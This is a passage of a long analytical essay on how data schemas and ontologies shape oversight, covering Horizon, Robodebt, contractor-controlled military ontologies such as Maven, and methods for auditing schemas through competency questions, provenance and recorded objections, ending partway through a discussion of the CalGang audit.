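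Horizon's lack of a dispute option mattered in court. The Post Office's *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment* describes a group action by 555 postmasters who sought damages for terminated contracts and prosecutions. The Post Office argued that the completed accounts bound the people who had submitted them. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"*, rejected that argument for subpostmasters who had reported a dispute to the helpline. That December, in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. The false figures were data errors, and the missing option made them harder to challenge.

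The experience of Alan Bates, the lead claimant, suggests that a place to record disputes would not have been enough. *Post Office Group Litigation* describes how the Post Office demanded £1,041 from him in July 2001, when suspense accounts still existed. He wrote to named individuals who were supposed to be dealing with the matter but didn't receive even an acknowledgement. The Post Office eventually wrote off the sum without explaining how the shortfall had arisen. The judge was satisfied that it wouldn't have done so if Bates had paid.

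### Cases that come to light

Robodebt and Horizon became famous because they hurt so many people. Nobody has counted the systems that have similar gaps and work well enough, so we can't tell from these cases how often such gaps cause harm. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a missing field seem more obviously dangerous than it did to the system's designers.

Robodebt's history provides a rough comparison. The department had matched its records against annual tax data since 2004, and that data also lacked fortnightly detail. But officers then averaged income fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement. The worst harm came after the department dropped most of its manual checks and greatly expanded the programme to meet savings targets. Either fortnightly tax data or the old procedure would have prevented debts like Dana's.

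It is harder to tell how much the lack of a dispute button mattered in the Horizon case. A button would not have fixed the software faults, and managers who ignored letters could have ignored disputes on a screen too. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, which helped prosecutors regardless of the options on the screen.

The health-risk algorithm provides the best evidence that data design alone can matter. Changing only the outcome it predicted nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The experiment measured who would have been selected, but not how much anyone's health would have improved.

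Famous cases can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Dana knew what she had earned, and a subpostmaster could count the cash in the till, so they had grounds to complain when a demand arrived. A patient whom the algorithm ranked too low received no letter and had no score to dispute. Researchers found that bias because they had access to the model's scores, its target and the patients' health records, access that outsiders rarely get.

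## Who decides the categories, and who can change them?

Whoever configures a platform decides most of its categories, and the organisation using it can change them only if it has the legal right, the staff and the time. In the most disputed example, American military commanders use contractors' software to combine intelligence and rank threats, and critics argue that the contractors have ended up deciding what counts as a threat.

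### Kamien's case against the contractors

Kamien (2026) argues in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* that the government gave away its definitions through a series of contracts that each looked harmless. Vendors now own the definitions of "threat", "readiness" and "escalation" in their command platforms and can change them without notice. Once a platform flags something as a threat, the label appears in briefings and influences commanders, so an engineer's choice of category serves as unofficial doctrine. In Kamien's experience, most senior leaders assume the categories come from published doctrine, and few have seen the ontology.

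In his main example, which is hypothetical, a platform has a category called "pre-crisis signaling", with a threshold that suits one region and one adversary. A different adversary then moves its forces in a way that an experienced regional analyst recognises as preparation. She rates the situation amber, but the system shows green. Because the definition is proprietary, she can't show her commander where its assumptions differ from her judgement.

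That fault is a badly set threshold rather than a schema gap, since the platform has a category for the danger. But secrecy would cause her the same trouble with a schema gap, because she might suspect that the ontology had no field for what she had noticed and have no way to check.

Kamien names Palantir's Gotham among the platforms, but he quotes no contract and describes no real case in which a vendor's definition misled a commander. He discloses that he founded and runs Mind-Alliance Systems, which sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients. A smaller firm like that could gain if the Pentagon bought definitions separately from large platforms.

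### Four tests of ownership

Kamien offers four questions for finding out whether an organisation owns its "map", by which he means the ontology and the data it structures. A single "no" means that it doesn't. The demolition example makes a useful trial, if the city wrote its buildings register itself and can edit it freely:

| Kamien's question | Answer for the buildings register |
|---|---|
| Does the map match your shared understanding of the subject? | No, because officials know that a building can have two uses |
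| Does the data follow the ontology faithfully? | Yes for building 17, but building 18's entry is out of date |
| Can you detect in real time when events stop fitting the map? | No, because a warehouse with a school looks like any other warehouse |
| Can you change the map at will? | Yes |

The city fails even though no contractor is involved. Of the four questions, only the one about changing the map depends directly on who controls it, so the Pentagon could take back control of every definition and still fail the other three.

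Kamien's proposal for expiry dates has a similar limit. He wants each classification, such as "military facility", to carry the date it was last verified, the evidence for it, and a deadline for rechecking it. After the deadline, the software would keep the record out of operational decisions until someone rechecked it. He argues that the military can't insist on such a field if a vendor controls the ontology. But the government runs the target database behind the Minab strike. By CNN's account, that database already warned officers about old intelligence, yet the government hadn't required them to obey the warnings.

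### Makonnen's "epistemic delegation"

In *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Yilma Makonnen, a graduate student in security studies at Georgetown University, worries instead about states' reliance on private systems to produce, organise and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions. The title is his term for this reliance. His main case is Palantir's work in Ukraine, where its software reportedly combines satellite images, drone video, radar and reports from the ground.

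Makonnen describes four mechanisms. The first is information filtering, in which a platform determines which data reach the user and in what form. The second is prioritisation, which makes some targets or options look more urgent than others. The third is opacity. Users may see the battlefield more clearly, while legislatures and auditors can't see how the software produced the picture. The fourth is dependence, which develops once a military has built its routines around the platform, because restricting it might then lead to deaths or lost battles. The mechanisms reinforce one another, since a government that depends on a platform has less leverage to demand access to its inner workings.

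The two arguments lead to different remedies. If the Pentagon bought every definition outright and then classified them all, it would meet Kamien's main demand, but a congressional committee would know no more than before. Makonnen wants the proper authorities to review how a system was used, without making its workings public. He also asks for rules on who can challenge a recommendation and how the system records disagreement. The usual checks on military aid don't cover these matters. An inspector can verify where a weapon is, and a contract review can confirm that a company delivered its service, but neither shows what the software led an officer to notice.

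### The reply that customers configure their own systems

Palantir's public documentation supports the view that the customer defines the categories using tools the vendor supplies, because the customer's own employees can configure the software.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), an independent study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly describes users of systems like Palantir's Maven Smart System creating their own displays and redesigning their own workflows. It credits the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps with a method in which soldiers and software engineers develop the system together, which differs from Kamien's picture of engineers improvising alone. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also said in September 2026 that operational staff take the process and "reconstruct it" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K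 personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The government has also written some categories itself. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Issues Inaugural Industry Challenge to Develop Data Ontology for Enterprise Workflows* reports that Stanley's office set out five categories for a logistics ontology in Maven (nodes, modes, resources, requirements and risk) and asked companies for data and applications to go with them.

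These examples show that contractors don't decide everything, but they don't show who defines the contested terms. A planner who builds a display of "ready" units chooses the layout and which units to include, but may not be able to edit the rule that makes a unit "ready". Nobody has published a list of who can change the definitions of "threat" or "readiness" in Maven, so both Kamien's claim and the reply to it rest on partial evidence.

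Local control can also create problems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that many units are acquiring and experimenting with such software independently, which helps innovation but makes coordination harder. Kamien complains that three programmes may define "readiness" in three ways and that no single office is responsible for the conflict. Such conflicts will become more common if every customer configures its own ontology.

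Common platforms are easier to defend on record-keeping. Makonnen concedes that they may leave better records than fragmented intelligence work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data needed to resupply artillery and plan air missions sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. An investigator would struggle to find the categories used in those files, let alone learn who chose them. In Kamien's example, a decision log like the one in Palantir's software would prove that the system showed green. To explain why, the log would also have to record the threshold in force that day, and an investigator could use it only with permission to read it.

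### How many people now work from the same categories

Use of Maven has grown quickly, although the available counts may not all measure the same thing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite 20,000 active users in 2025 and report that all combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region or specialty, had licences by early 2026. A senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper gave figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

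Stanley said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the Iran campaign. That is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. A flawed definition that affected one target in a thousand would have affected 13 targets.

Maven is also spreading beyond targeting. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) dates a large expansion of the Marine Corps' licences to 1 October, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that all of the Corps' commands can now use the system. Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), so a single definition of "readiness" could influence both a war plan and a budget request. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

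In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal, permanently funded programme by the end of September. The contract's ceiling had already passed $1 billion in 2025. Makonnen's point about dependence applies here, because commanders have one fewer alternative each time Maven replaces a system.

Oversight staff have not grown to match. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* that the Pentagon fix this shortage and decide how often its forum on these issues should meet. The office deals with AI in general, and reviewing ontologies would add to its work.

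### Congress's working group

In section 1504 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, Congress created a Data Ontology Governance Working Group for the whole defence department. Its purpose is to help systems exchange data, improve information sharing and support better decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Kamien writes that the new structure sits under the department's chief data officer and is meant to set baseline standards. As of March, he wrote, it did not yet cover the command platforms that most needed such standards.

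A group that sets shared definitions could do its job well without helping a reviewer notice what is missing, because systems can use the same definitions and still leave things out.

The new group's authority matters as much as its purpose. *DIOWG Evening Session* (2024), a presentation from an earlier DoD-IC Ontology Working Group, described a body of defence and intelligence specialists that makes recommendations and does not try to dictate compliance. The new group can bind a vendor only if its standards are written into contracts or into orders to the offices that write those contracts. No public account of the new group's decisions appears to have been published by early December 2026.

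Companies also have an interest in this body. While it was still a proposal, an executive at Integrated Data Services publicly supported it and called his firm's product crucial to the effort, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Integrated Data Services’ Jeff Haberman Discusses Proposed DOD Ontology Governance Working Group*.

The fiscal year 2027 bill seems to have other priorities. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reviews the AI provisions in the House and Senate drafts and describes rules on autonomous weapons, AI incident reporting, large-scale use of AI agents and competition in buying AI, but none on ontologies. This is weak evidence that the drafts contain none, because the review also doesn't mention section 1504 of the 2026 act, which Congress didn't place among that act's AI provisions.

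Basumallik and colleagues describe a separate team that must assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, a threshold Maven passed long ago. The team's framework has to cover performance, documentation, testing, security and ethical principles. A model could meet all of these requirements and still sort buildings into a list of categories that doesn't include schools.

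### Why open interfaces don't settle meanings

The Pentagon already has a policy against dependence on one vendor, called the modular open systems approach. The law requires it for major weapons programmes, and it makes contractors build systems in replaceable parts with published interfaces. Kamien supports the policy but points out that it covers how systems exchange data, not what the data mean.

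Suppose the interface standard requires every system to report a unit's readiness as "yes" or "no". One system reports "yes" if the unit can deploy within 72 hours, and another if 90% of its vehicles work. A unit with working vehicles but no fuel is ready in the second system and not in the first. Both messages are valid, and the interface passes every test. The commander sees the contradiction only if both reports arrive together.

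Reference ontologies try to fix the meanings themselves. The most general is Basic Formal Ontology, which contains no military terms. It divides the world into things that persist through time, such as buildings, and things that happen, such as lessons. It also separates a thing from its roles, which depend on circumstances and can change while the thing stays physically the same. Building 17 could have roles as both a school and a warehouse. A designer who followed this distinction would be less likely to give each building a single "use".

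The Common Core Ontologies sit one level down and supply terms that many subjects share, such as facilities and organisations. The research company CUBRC began them in 2010 with money from the intelligence agencies' research fund, according to the University at Buffalo (2024), where the philosopher Barry Smith works on ontologies. They were originally meant to help draw usable intelligence quickly from unfamiliar sources. In *Common Core Ontologies*, Jensen (2024) explains that anyone describing a new subject should need to add only the terms specific to it. A city could take "facility" from the shared set and add "weekend school" itself, but it could also conform to either ontology without adding that term.

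The Joint Doctrine Ontology, a trial project from the 2010s, turned definitions from the American military's joint publications into a form software can use. Kamien considers it both proof that the approach works and the best illustration of why it is hard. Doctrine writers leave room for judgement, but software needs an exact rule. Whoever turns "preparing to attack" into a threshold is making military policy, whether they work for a vendor or the government.

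Kamien would limit the task by tying every element of an ontology to a question that a commander needs answered, such as whether a unit can deploy within 72 hours. This keeps the ontology small and testable, but leaves out whatever nobody thought to ask about. For example, a field for pupils would come from asking "Who else uses this building?" rather than "Is this a military facility?" The people who choose the questions therefore need to include some who might ask about a building's other users. Kamien proposes a board that would include operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars of crises, but doesn't mention specialists in civilian harm.

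### When AI changes the categories

An ontology can change even after careful review. Kamien warns that a coding agent asked to tidy a program may rename categories, merge thresholds or reorganise the classification rules without recognising that the labels have a meaning in doctrine. Each edit is small, and nobody decides to change the ontology as a whole. He writes that this is already happening but gives no example from a command platform.

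The city's register shows what such edits could do:

| Edit | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a category | "Teaching" becomes "education" | A rule that blocks the demolition of "teaching" buildings stops working |
| Merge categories | "Storage" and "teaching" become "non-residential" | Building 19 now looks like a warehouse |
| Add a category | "Worship" joins the list | Older entries look as if a surveyor had considered it and ruled it out |
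| Move a threshold | A building counts as disused after 6 months, not 12 | More buildings join the list although nothing about them has changed |

After the merge, nobody can tell from "non-residential" which of the old values a building had. The renaming loses no information, because anyone can reverse it, but it may be more dangerous. If a rule lets an ordinary reviewer approve a demolition when the use is not "teaching", every school in the register now meets that condition. A good coding agent would find the rule and update it, provided the rule was in the files it could read.

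*Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) presents the joint statement of Olympia, a summit held in Crete in November 2026. Its open questions include which changes to an ontology people can delegate to language models, how to explain every accepted change to the ontology's owners, and how domain experts, engineers and agents should share responsibility for the ontology's correctness. Huawei supported the summit and employs one of the two coordinating authors, though most of the signatories work at universities and public institutes.

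The statement doesn't answer these questions, but it includes a minimum condition for updates to an agent's memory. If O is the ontology and S the facts the agent will hold after the update, the agent may accept the update only if

O ∪ S is consistent,

meaning that the facts and the ontology together contain no contradiction. Tzitzikas and colleagues add that consistency doesn't establish that a fact is correct or that an action is acceptable. The merged register shows why a similar test would not be enough for changes to the ontology itself. "Building 19 is non-residential" contradicts nothing, so the merge would pass.

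A city could reasonably let an agent correct spelling and draft definitions. It could also accept name changes automatically if the software first listed every rule, tool and form that used the old name. A person who knows what the categories are for should review merges and new thresholds, and the city should keep the old values so that these changes can be undone. Kamien similarly wants every change logged, with a way to review and reverse it. This process can fail if there are too many changes to review. If agents proposed 200 changes a week and each took a reviewer an hour, the city would need five full-time reviewers to avoid approving changes that nobody had thought about.

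Agents could also help with the checking. One could compare last month's ontology with this month's and report any rule that refers to a category that no longer exists. This work is tedious for people, and the agent's results are easy to test because the correct answer is in the files.

### One ontology, one omission

An official ontology could spread one mistake to everyone who uses it. Jensen describes the Common Core Ontologies as a "single point of integration". If they lack a term, every system that relies on them alone will lack it too.

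In theory, separate systems reduce the risk that every system omits the same category. Suppose each of six systems has a 20% chance of lacking a field for part-time schools, and their designers work independently. The chance that all six lack it is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 15,600, compared with 1 in 5 for a single shared system. But an official who looks at only one of the six still has a 1 in 5 chance of finding no such field. The other five help only if somebody compares them, and the 2019 note about Minab went unread in a separate tool. Real designers also copy one another and read the same doctrine, so their omissions will overlap.

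Once someone finds a gap in a shared ontology, one correction can reach every user, whereas fixing the same gap in six separate systems means persuading six owners.

Kamien complains that leaders never ask for a second model built on different assumptions, yet he also wants AI outputs to pass through the authoritative ontology before any person sees them. If an agent read the surveyor's margin note and reported a weekend school, a strict filter would remove the report because the ontology had no such term. A filter that instead let the report through with the label "not in the ontology" would show the reviewer where the official categories had failed.

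The layered design of the military's reference ontologies allows systems to share the few general terms they need to exchange data, while local staff add their own terms beneath them. But systems would have to pass those additions along with the record. If a clerk in the education office adds "weekend school" and the demolition reviewer's software displays only the shared terms, the reviewer will still see the building listed as a warehouse.

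## How would an auditor examine a schema?

An auditor would list the questions that the decision depends on, test whether the schema can hold an answer to each, and then look for cases that none of those questions anticipated. Ontology engineers have written and tested such questions for about thirty years, though mostly when designing an ontology and not when inspecting one already in use. The full sequence below is a proposal that joins their methods to some simpler checks:

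| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| 1. List the questions that the decision must answer | Established in ontology design |
| 2. Test whether the schema can express each answer | Established in ontology design |
| 3. Trace facts that disappear between the source and the screen | Proposal |
| 4. Find out what blanks and "other" mean in practice | Proposal |
| 5. Look for dates, sources and disputes | Established for dates and sources, experimental for disputes |
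| 6. Compare the schema with cases from outside it | Proposal, with a precedent in medicine |

Kamien's four tests mainly concern who controls the schema, but the auditor's steps are the same whoever controls it. Auditors end with a list of questions they can't answer using the schema, rather than a score. Tzitzikas and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed measures of an ontology's quality, so a score would mean little.

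### Questions the schema should answer

A competency question is one that an ontology must be able to answer. Grüninger and Fox (1995), in *The Role of Competency Questions in Enterprise Engineering*, used such questions for models of businesses. One example is what happens to orders if the company buys another machine. They consider an ontology adequate for a task only if its definitions and rules are enough to state and answer such questions.

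The TOVE project's *Enterprise Modelling Methodology* summarises a five-step method for designing an ontology. Designers describe some scenarios, write questions in ordinary language, define the ontology's terms in formal logic, rewrite the questions in those terms, and add rules that fix what the terms mean. An auditor can use the rewriting step to test an existing schema. If the schema's fields are id, address, use, owner and last survey, the question "Does anyone use building 17 at weekends?" can't be rewritten as a query, because no field records who uses a building or on which days. In a doubtful case, the auditor can look for two possible versions of a building that have the same row but different answers to the question, which would show that the schema can't answer it.

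Ren, Parvizi and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Competency Question-driven Ontology Authoring*, combine these questions with the common programming practice of writing a test before the code that has to pass it. The city could keep its questions as tests and rerun them after every change to the schema. "Which buildings are used for teaching?" would have failed as soon as somebody merged "storage" and "teaching" into "non-residential".

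The method is weak as an audit because it tests an ontology against its designers' own questions. Grüninger and Fox want an ontology to contain everything its questions need and nothing more, so a register designed to answer "What is the main use?" passes its own test. The designers' questions are still worth running, because *CQ4OE* (2026), a benchmark for ontologies built by language models, cites earlier findings that existing ontologies often match their own questions poorly. But the auditor also needs questions from the people who make the decision or are affected by it, including demolition crews, surveyors and neighbours.

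### Questions from language models

Language models can draft many questions quickly. Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues (2026), in *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions*, gave five models the same descriptions of five planned ontologies, on subjects from museum collections to the treatment of depression. Each model wrote between 8 and 35 questions per subject. Average relevance was between 3 and 4 on a four-point scale, but in 33 of the 50 comparisons between two models on one subject, no question from one model closely matched any from the other. The largest overlap was 56%, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 on a system for recommending national parks.

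Alharbi and colleagues conclude that one model is not enough and that people should refine the results. That seems right, though their software compared questions by a similarity score and may have missed some paraphrases. Newer models might also overlap more.

The relevance scores deserve less weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned them, including those for its own questions, and the researchers checked only 12 ratings by hand. A question about a stated requirement scored 4, while one that introduced an unnecessary requirement nobody had mentioned scored 1. "Does a school meet here at weekends?" would probably score 1 or 2 for a brief about clearing disused buildings. An auditor who used such scores to shorten a list of questions might delete the most useful one.

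People still write clearer questions than automated tools do. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (2025) found that questions written by people were the most readable and the least complex, and produced the most agreement among the ontology engineers who judged them. *Bench4KE* (Lippolis, Ragagni and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard test for question-writing tools, with reference questions from four real projects. A high score means that a tool can reproduce questions people had already thought of. None of these studies measured whether a model can find what a finished schema lacks.

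### Tools that check an ontology's structure

OntoClean is a method for finding mistakes in a hierarchy of categories, in which every member of a category must also belong to the category above it. In *Evaluating Ontological Decisions with OntoClean*, Guarino and Welty (2002) start by asking whether a category is rigid, meaning that its members can't stop belonging to it. "Person" is rigid, but "student" isn't, because any student can stop being one. A category that all its members could leave must not be placed above a rigid one. If "person" came under "student", every person would be a student and could never stop being one.

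Suppose the city's ontology placed "warehouse", meaning a type of structure, under "storage building". The building at 4 Canal Street will be a warehouse for as long as it stands, but its owner could stop storing things there at any time. An auditor using OntoClean would flag the link, and the city could repair it by treating storage as a role of the building, as in Basic Formal Ontology.

An auditor using OntoClean also checks identity, meaning what makes two things count as the same. If a schema classed schools as a kind of building, two weekend schools sharing one warehouse would be two schools but only one building, which is a contradiction. The auditor would find nothing wrong with the city's actual register this way, though, because it is a flat table with no hierarchy to check.

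A program called OOPS! (the OntOlogy Pitfall Scanner) automates some checks by searching for known mistakes. At one stage it could detect 21 of the 29 in its catalogue. *OOPS! catalogue of common pitfalls* (Poveda, 2016) says the program can't detect faults that depend on the subject or on the ontology's requirements, so users have to look for those themselves. A missing category for weekend schools is one of these faults, so a clean scan is no evidence that a schema is complete.

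*Bias in ontologies* (Keet, 2021) provides a checklist for the manual part, with eight sources of bias: philosophy, purpose, scientific disagreement, level of detail, language, social customs, politics or religion, and economics. Level of detail is closest to the city's problem. Keet's example is a database of attacks in which "government building" is the only category, so a state hospital and a military base get the same label.

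Keet applied the list to three ontologies for COVID-19 data and found at least four of the eight sources in each. CODO allowed only a spouse to be recorded as an infected family member, so a health worker couldn't use it to trace an infection through a grandparent in the same home. COVoc had a term for male patients but none for female patients, which made research on women harder to find. The classification is one researcher's judgement, but anyone can check the examples against the ontology files.

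An auditor can't tell from a category's absence why it is missing. As Keet points out, the designers may have thought the detail unnecessary or run out of time. The auditor should ask them and have them record the reason in the schema for the next auditor.

### From the survey form to the screen

None of these tools would have found the surveyor's note about the weekend classes, because they examine a schema and not the facts that people left out when they filled it. To find those, the auditor has to start from the original documents and follow individual facts forward:

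| Fact about building 17 | Survey form | Register | Ontology layer | Agent's tool | Reviewer's screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Date of survey | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Weekend classes | in the margin | no | no | no | no |

A builder can restore the date by changing the tool's settings, while the classes need a new place in the register.

The rarer the lost facts are, the more forms the auditor should read. If 2% of forms have a note about part-time occupants, a random sample of 50 has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The demolition list has only 41 warehouses, so the auditor can read every form.

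The auditor should ask the people who left fields blank what they meant, because a blank could mean "I looked and found nobody" or "I didn't look", and the schema should have a different entry for each. If there is an "other" category, the auditor can read a sample of its cases. Finding ten disused chapels in the sample would be a good reason to add a category for chapels.

The city's register has no "other" category, so buildings that fit no category are mixed in with those that do. Keet gives the example of CIDO, a COVID-19 ontology with some distinctly American categories. Someone in Ireland using it to record the walk-through test centre at Dublin Airport might have had to call it a drive-through. Surveyors probably remember making choices like that, so the auditor should ask them which buildings were hardest to classify.

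The auditor then checks whether each important entry has a date and a source. Tzitzikas and colleagues want both attached to every item in an AI agent's memory, which they write as

prov(x) = ⟨source, time⟩,

and they want an agent with low confidence in an item to go back to the evidence. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, supplies a vocabulary for such histories. It distinguishes entities, such as documents, from activities, such as typing up a form, and from the people or software responsible. In these terms, building 17's "storage" entry came from a survey form through a clerk's typing. A link from the entry to a scan of the form would let a reviewer read about the classes.

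### Cases from outside

Besides asking questions and reading the city's documents, an auditor can study incidents from elsewhere, which can reveal gaps that nobody in the city suspected. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, describes a medical example in which Geller and Kollapally (2021) found that gaps in ontologies had led to under-reporting of race-specific incidents. They systematically analysed real incidents and outside vocabularies, which allowed them to suggest remedies.

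The city's auditor could collect reports of demolition accidents, neighbours' complaints and fire brigade call-outs, including some from other cities. For each one, the auditor would try to fill in the city's register as it would have looked the day before. If demolition workers elsewhere once found people sleeping in an empty shop, the auditor would find that the register has no way to describe them. The collection will over-represent accidents dramatic enough for someone to report.

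An auditor can also find missing values by comparing the schema with another organisation's. Keet found that CODO had a "pending" result for COVID-19 tests, while CIDO had "presumptive positive" and no neutral value for a patient still waiting for a result. Anyone comparing the two lists can see this difference without knowing much about medicine.

### A short audit of the buildings register

Five questions are too few for a real audit, but they show the kind of result an audit produces. The time estimates below assume 41 warehouses, an hour for each visit and ten minutes for each telephone call.

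| Question | Result | Proposed change | Cost in data collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone use the building at any time of the week? | Fails: one use per building, with no days | A row for each use, with days, and a "not checked" value | A weekend visit to each building: 41 hours |
| How old is the information about its use? | Partly passes: one date covers the whole row, and the agent's tool omits it | A date for each use, which the tool returns | None for existing dates, then a few seconds per entry |
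| Who could tell us what happens inside? | Fails: "owner" means the landlord in some rows and the tenant in others | Separate fields for owner and occupier, with telephone numbers | A call about each building: 7 hours |
| Does another city office describe this address differently? | Fails: no relation to the education office's list | A link to the list, with both descriptions on the screen if they conflict | No visits; a clerk checks about 30 doubtful address matches at five minutes each: 2.5 hours |
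| Has anyone disputed this entry or rejected this demolition before? | Fails: the register stores verdicts without reasons | A table of objections | None at first, then a few minutes per objection |

The city should start with the link to the education office, which is the cheapest repair that would find the school in building 17. The link would miss a school the education office has never heard of. Phone calls might find such a school, since Orme Haulage presumably knows who is upstairs, and they would cost about a sixth as much as the visits. But an owner who wants a building demolished has a reason not to mention the people in it. The city could therefore make the calls first and save its weekend visits for buildings about to be approved for demolition.

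Until someone makes those calls and visits, the "not checked" value will distinguish the 41 unexamined buildings from buildings that are empty at weekends.

Of the other two buildings in the example, the audit helps only with building 18, by drawing attention to the age of its survey.

### Recording an objection

An audit might take place once a year, but reviewers and surveyors find cases every week that don't fit the schema. They need somewhere to report these cases, and two recent designs suggest what to store.

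Akhtar and Freeman's system has reviewers challenge an AI agent's reasons instead of just approving its label, and it records every challenge. Each entry has a sequence number, the reviewer's identity, the action, the argument concerned and a reason. The design also keeps rejected arguments, so an auditor can recalculate the result later without running the AI model again. Akhtar and Freeman use PROV to describe how the evidence, arguments and people are connected, though their software doesn't store its records in PROV's format.

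The demonstration concerns a temperature sensor in a building's air system whose name includes "DISCH". One agent saw only the name and argued that the sensor measures discharge air. Another had read in the manual that the sensor is in a mixed-air chamber. The two labels started with nearly equal scores, 0.045 and 0.044. The reviewer rejected an objection to "mixed air" that relied on the name alone, and that label's score rose to 0.821. The reviewer then added an argument citing the manual, which raised the score to 1.758. The software chose "mixed air", and the record included the manual's section number, the rejected argument and the reason for rejecting it.

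This example covered one sensor on an invented site with 247 data points. It shows that the mechanism works, but Akhtar and Freeman haven't measured whether it improves decisions. They also acknowledge that in their current software a second edit to an argument overwrites the first, which loses part of the history an auditor would want. The software also scored two of the three available labels separately even though they were equivalent in the standard they came from, which a schema audit could have caught before anyone argued about the sensor.

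In this design, a reviewer's challenge concerns a single item, although later cases could use the result as a precedent. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system that lets users change the schema too, so that one objection can correct many later cases. The system reads medical guidelines on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and builds arguments for and against each treatment. Each argument applies only to certain patients, so the system also builds a schema of the facts it must extract from a patient's description.

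For one patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, the system wrongly recommended surgery. Its schema had fields for the conditions that rule surgery out, but the language model filling them in did not classify a tumour in the thalamus as meeting those conditions. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two fields and adjusted the weights of some arguments about radiotherapy. Across all 360 test patients, the share of recommendations that matched the expected ones rose from 80% to 88%, which is about 250 more matches out of 3,240 recommendations.

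One complaint led to a large gain, which is a good argument for letting users' objections change the schema. The patients were synthetic, however, so the gain may be different in other settings. The researchers also made both changes together, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the clearer fields. When they just gave the same language model the guidelines and asked about each treatment, it matched only about three fewer recommendations, though it generated roughly ten times as much text. Patients differed only in sex and in four facts that an oncologist had identified as important, so the experiment didn't test whether a user would notice a missing field.

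The city could combine the two designs. A reviewer who objects to building 17's row would choose between "this entry is wrong" and "no permitted value fits", then add a reason and any evidence. The city would send "wrong entry" objections to a surveyor and "no permitted value" objections to whoever maintains the schema. If six reviewers in a year report that no permitted value fits for the "use" field, the next auditor can start with that field.

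### The log has a schema too

A decision log is another table whose fields somebody chose. Suppose the city logs the building, the agent's recommendation, the reviewer, the verdict and the time. One official calls the owner, hears that the upper floor is empty and approves the demolition. Another approves a similar demolition after glancing at the screen. Their entries look alike, so an auditor can't tell from the log how carefully officials check the agent's work.

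*AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026) proposes an ontology for describing AI agents in health care. Its 252 categories cover human reviews, overrides, escalations and incidents, as well as models and tools. It separates what an agent wrote from the action it proposed, and a model in general from the version that was running at the time. An investigator might need either distinction to work out how a mistake happened.

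Li and Tao tested the ontology with 12 competency questions written as database queries, and all 12 returned the expected answers. Because the queries ran on example data, the test shows that the ontology can hold such answers but doesn't show that a hospital will record them.

Li and Tao also had GPT-5.1 rate how fully 279 papers on health AI agents described their systems. Information on governance and safety, which includes human review and overrides, was partial or missing in 83% of the papers. Information on evaluation was partial or missing in 26% of the papers to which it applied. Li and Tao didn't have a group of people check these ratings, and a research paper isn't an operating log. Still, the lack of detail in published descriptions gives an auditor reason to check whether a system's log covers human review.

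The city could add four fields to its logs, beyond whatever the law requires: the version of the schema in force, the fields on the reviewer's screen, any other source the reviewer consulted, and the reason for the verdict. Software can fill in the first two automatically. The reviewer would have to enter the other two, which takes time, and a compulsory text box would soon fill up with stock phrases. Choosing from a short list of sources that includes "nothing beyond the screen" would take a few seconds and give the auditor answers to count, but reviewers will choose that option honestly only if it isn't held against them.

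## Would schema audits improve oversight?

Schema audits would probably improve oversight in some settings, but no published study seems to have compared reviewers' decisions before and after one. The closest evidence comes from two official audits of police gang data and a small experiment with dataset documentation. Researchers and the manufacturer of the health-risk algorithm also worked on a fix for a badly chosen field, but they didn't measure the effect on patients' care.

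### California's audit of CalGang

CalGang is a database in which Californian police forces share intelligence on suspected gang members. It had records on more than 150,000 people in November 2015. To add someone, an officer normally had to record that they met at least two of ten criteria, such as having gang tattoos or admitting membership.

The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) examined four police agencies. The auditors drew 100 people from the database, with 563 recorded criteria between them, and compared each criterion with the arrest report or field notes behind it. They also checked nine gangs and 129 juvenile records, and ran electronic tests on the whole database. Most of their findings concerned accuracy, but several concerned what the fields and categories allowed:

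| Finding | What it concerned |
|---|---|
| 131 of 563 criteria lacked adequate support | Accuracy |
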